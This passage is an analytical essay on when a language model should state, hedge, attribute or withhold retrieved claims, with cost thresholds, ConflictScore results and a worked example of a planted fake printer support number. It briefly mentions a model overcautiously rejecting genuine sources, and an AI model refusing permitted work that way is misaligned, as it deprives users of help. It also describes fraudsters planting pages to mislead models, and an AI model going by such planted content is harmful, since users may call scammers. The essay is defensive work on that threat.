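OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes of an uncertain question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't show how much better each outcome is than the next, so it isn't enough to determine when to hedge. Suppose the five outcomes score 10, 8, 0, −20 and −90, and *p* is the probability that the model's answer is right. The model should then give no answer when *p* is below 20/28 (about 0.71), a confident answer when *p* is above 70/72 (about 0.97), and a hedged answer in between.

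This assumes that hedging protects people. If users act on a hedged answer exactly as they would on a confident one, the two have the same value, and the model should say nothing unless *p* exceeds 0.9.

The most common hedge is attribution. When a model adds "according to this site", it is claiming only that the site contains the information, which is almost certain to be true. But users normally take the reply as an answer to their question, and few check the source. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary on only 1% of their visits to pages with a summary.

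Suppose a fraction *q* of users check an attributed claim and so avoid the harm if it is false. The cost of a false claim falls to (1 − *q*)*F*, and the threshold becomes

(1 − *q*)*F* / ((1 − *q*)*F* + *W*).

When *F* is 99 times *W*, the threshold stays at 0.99 if 1% of users check. It falls only to 0.98 if half of them do, and to 0.91 if nine in ten do. Even these reductions overstate how much attribution helps, because a user who follows the link to a planted page will find the same false claim there.

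Defamation law is similarly strict. Someone who repeats a libel is generally as liable as the person who first published it, even if they name their source accurately. The main exceptions protect fair reports of court hearings and other official proceedings, where the public has an interest in knowing what someone said. Attribution likewise works best for a model when the user has an interest in knowing what someone said. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks why one company wants to buy another, and little is known beyond what has been reported. The recommended reply describes what the reports suggest and adds that neither company has confirmed it.

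Attribution can be useful even when the user ignores it. Marchal and colleagues list falsifiability among the properties that would make an AI agent trustworthy, and a named source lets a journalist or the builder trace an error later. This is a reason for the model to cite sources in every answer, but not a reason to include a claim it would otherwise have left out.

### Reporting disagreement

Retrieved documents often conflict. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, June 2026) cites an earlier finding that a quarter of open-domain questions bring back contradictory evidence even when the question is unambiguous. The paper proposes a way to measure whether a model's answer acknowledges such conflicts. Software splits the answer into short factual claims, and a language model labels each retrieved document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. The main score is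 the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts, so lower is better. A companion score is the share of relevant documents that contradict a claim, averaged over all the claims.

A document counts as support even if it backs only part of a claim. "Everyone should get vaccinated" is contested if some documents list medical exceptions. All the documents can support a sentence that recommends vaccination for most people, but not for those with certain allergies.

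The labelling seems accurate enough to be useful. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly judged whether the documents conflicted in 93% of 2,293 test cases. The researchers examined 50 of the errors and attributed 28 to wrong labels in the test data.

Liu and colleagues then had three models write 100 short reports each from passages known to disagree. With a plain prompt, 51% to 54% of the claims were contested. Telling the models to be cautious and hedge lowered this by one or two percentage points. A longer prompt, with rules about attributing information and noting conflicts, did no better overall and raised the contested share for Qwen3-32B from 54% to 56%. The metric may partly explain these results. If a report says that one source found a benefit and another found none, the software can split the sentence into two one-sided claims and count both as contested, although a reader would call the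 report balanced.

Pointing out specific conflicts worked better than general advice. Four models used Google results to answer questions from a two-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They then received a list of conflicts between their answers and the documents, and answered again. Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points. Where the software had detected a conflict, the second attempt corrected 37% to 74% of the wrong answers and made 2% to 4% of the right ones wrong. One model, for example, first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then switched to the wrong answer because several authoritative-looking pages said otherwise.

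ConflictScore treats all documents as equally reliable. In a preliminary test, Liu and colleagues had one model, gpt-oss-20b, rate how trustworthy the documents were before answering again. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 85.03% to 85.19%, which is roughly one more right answer on about 800 questions. We can learn little from this about how much source quality matters under attack, because nobody had planted false pages for these questions.

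A single planted page can create a disagreement between sources, so a model should mention a conflicting claim only if, after weighing the evidence, the claim is still probable enough to affect what the user does. Listing two conflicting phone numbers may be worse than listing neither, because some users will dial the wrong one.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's October 2025 text covers most of the options between stating a claim and saying nothing. A model that lacks confidence should use a tool to gather more information, hedge, or explain that it can't answer confidently, and it should take particular care when an error could cause real harm. It should leave out details that are both uncertain and unnecessary. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a revision in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called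 "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

The 2025 text is less helpful about which retrieved claims deserve confidence, though one example shows a model judging a source. A web page invites people to check whether they qualify for a tax credit by putting their social security number into a web address. The model is supposed to keep searching and direct the user to the tax agency's own resources. Those resources are a second channel, meaning a route to the answer that whoever wrote the doubtful page does not control.

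The examples about contact details are weaker. When a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number, the model should give the office number and refuse to give a personal one. OpenAI presents this as a matter of privacy, and the example doesn't cover how the model knows that the office number is genuine. In another example, the model lists estate agents who "seem to have the most online presence", along with their contact details, although online presence is among the easiest things for an adversary to fake.

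Anthropic's constitution relies more on the model's judgement. For example, Claude should trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but be sceptical of unreliable websites. Anthropic also wants Claude to convey exactly as much confidence as it has, without hedging everything or refusing whenever it is in doubt. A model that avoided every falsehood by declining would also reject many genuine sources, as Claude did with the OpenClaw skills.

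Both companies let the model set the threshold. But Anthropic says a clear rule is better than judgement when errors would do serious harm, when judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. Giving out support numbers meets all three conditions.

### A support telephone number

Suppose a user whose printer has stopped working asks a language model for the manufacturer's support number. The model searches the web and finds the same number in a directory of helplines, a blog post about printer faults and a forum comment. It learned this number only partly in training, so before reading the pages it would assign a 50% probability to the number being genuine.

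The system first checks who published each page. None of the pages is on the maker's own domain, so none is a statement from the maker. The directory is the best of the three sources, and the system estimates an 80% chance that it is reliable.

Fraudsters plant support numbers because callers may hand over card details or control of their computers. Given that motive, an unreliable source would be certain to publish this number whether or not it was the maker's. The report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 5, as in the earlier calculation for this kind of source.

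The three pages print the number with the same odd spacing and misspell the printer's name in the same way, so the system treats them as one report. Multiplying even odds by 5 gives 5 to 1, a probability of 0.83.

Suppose that calling a fraudster would cost the user $990 on average, and that withholding a genuine number would waste $10 worth of the user's time. The threshold for giving out the number is then 990/1,000, or 0.99. If the probability that the number is genuine is 0.83, giving it out would cost the user $165 on average, compared with about $8 for withholding it. That probability would meet the more-likely-than-not standard of draft Rule 901(c), but it is far too low here. Naming the directory as the source would not lower the threshold enough to matter.

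The decision depends heavily on the test for independence. If the system had counted the pages as three independent reports, their combined ratio would have been 125 and the probability 99.2%, just enough for the system to give out the number. A 1.1% chance that all three shared an origin would be enough to lower that probability to the threshold.

The model should now check a second channel, the contact page on the maker's own site, at an address it has already tied to the company. Suppose such pages list 90% of genuine support numbers and, because some sites get hacked, 0.1% of fake ones. Finding the number there has a likelihood ratio of 900 and raises the probability that it is genuine to 99.98%. The model can then state the number and cite the page. If the page lists a different number, the model should give that one instead.

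If the system can't find the maker's site, the model should not give a number, even with a warning, because some users would call it anyway. It can instead explain that it found a number only on unofficial pages, that fake support lines are common, and that the warranty card or the printer's own software should have the right one. Pointing to the warranty card also means the user loses less when the model withholds the number, which further raises the threshold for giving it.

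Suppose the same user asks, out of curiosity, what year the company sold its first colour printer, and the only answer comes from a similar directory. A wrong answer would do about as little harm as no answer, so the threshold is 0.5. The same even odds and ratio of 5 give a probability of 0.83, which is well above it. The model should state the year and link to the page, without a warning.

The evidence for the year is also likely to be stronger than this, because hardly anyone benefits from a false one. If an unreliable site would give this year only one time in ten, the ratio is 41 and the probability is about 98%. High stakes and strong motives to deceive tend to occur together, because the liar often gains what the user loses.

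The same question can have higher stakes for one user than for another, and the model has to judge the stakes from what the user tells it. If the conversation shows that the user is preparing for a patent dispute, where the date of a first sale can decide the case, the threshold should rise well above 0.5 and the model should look for the company's own sales records.
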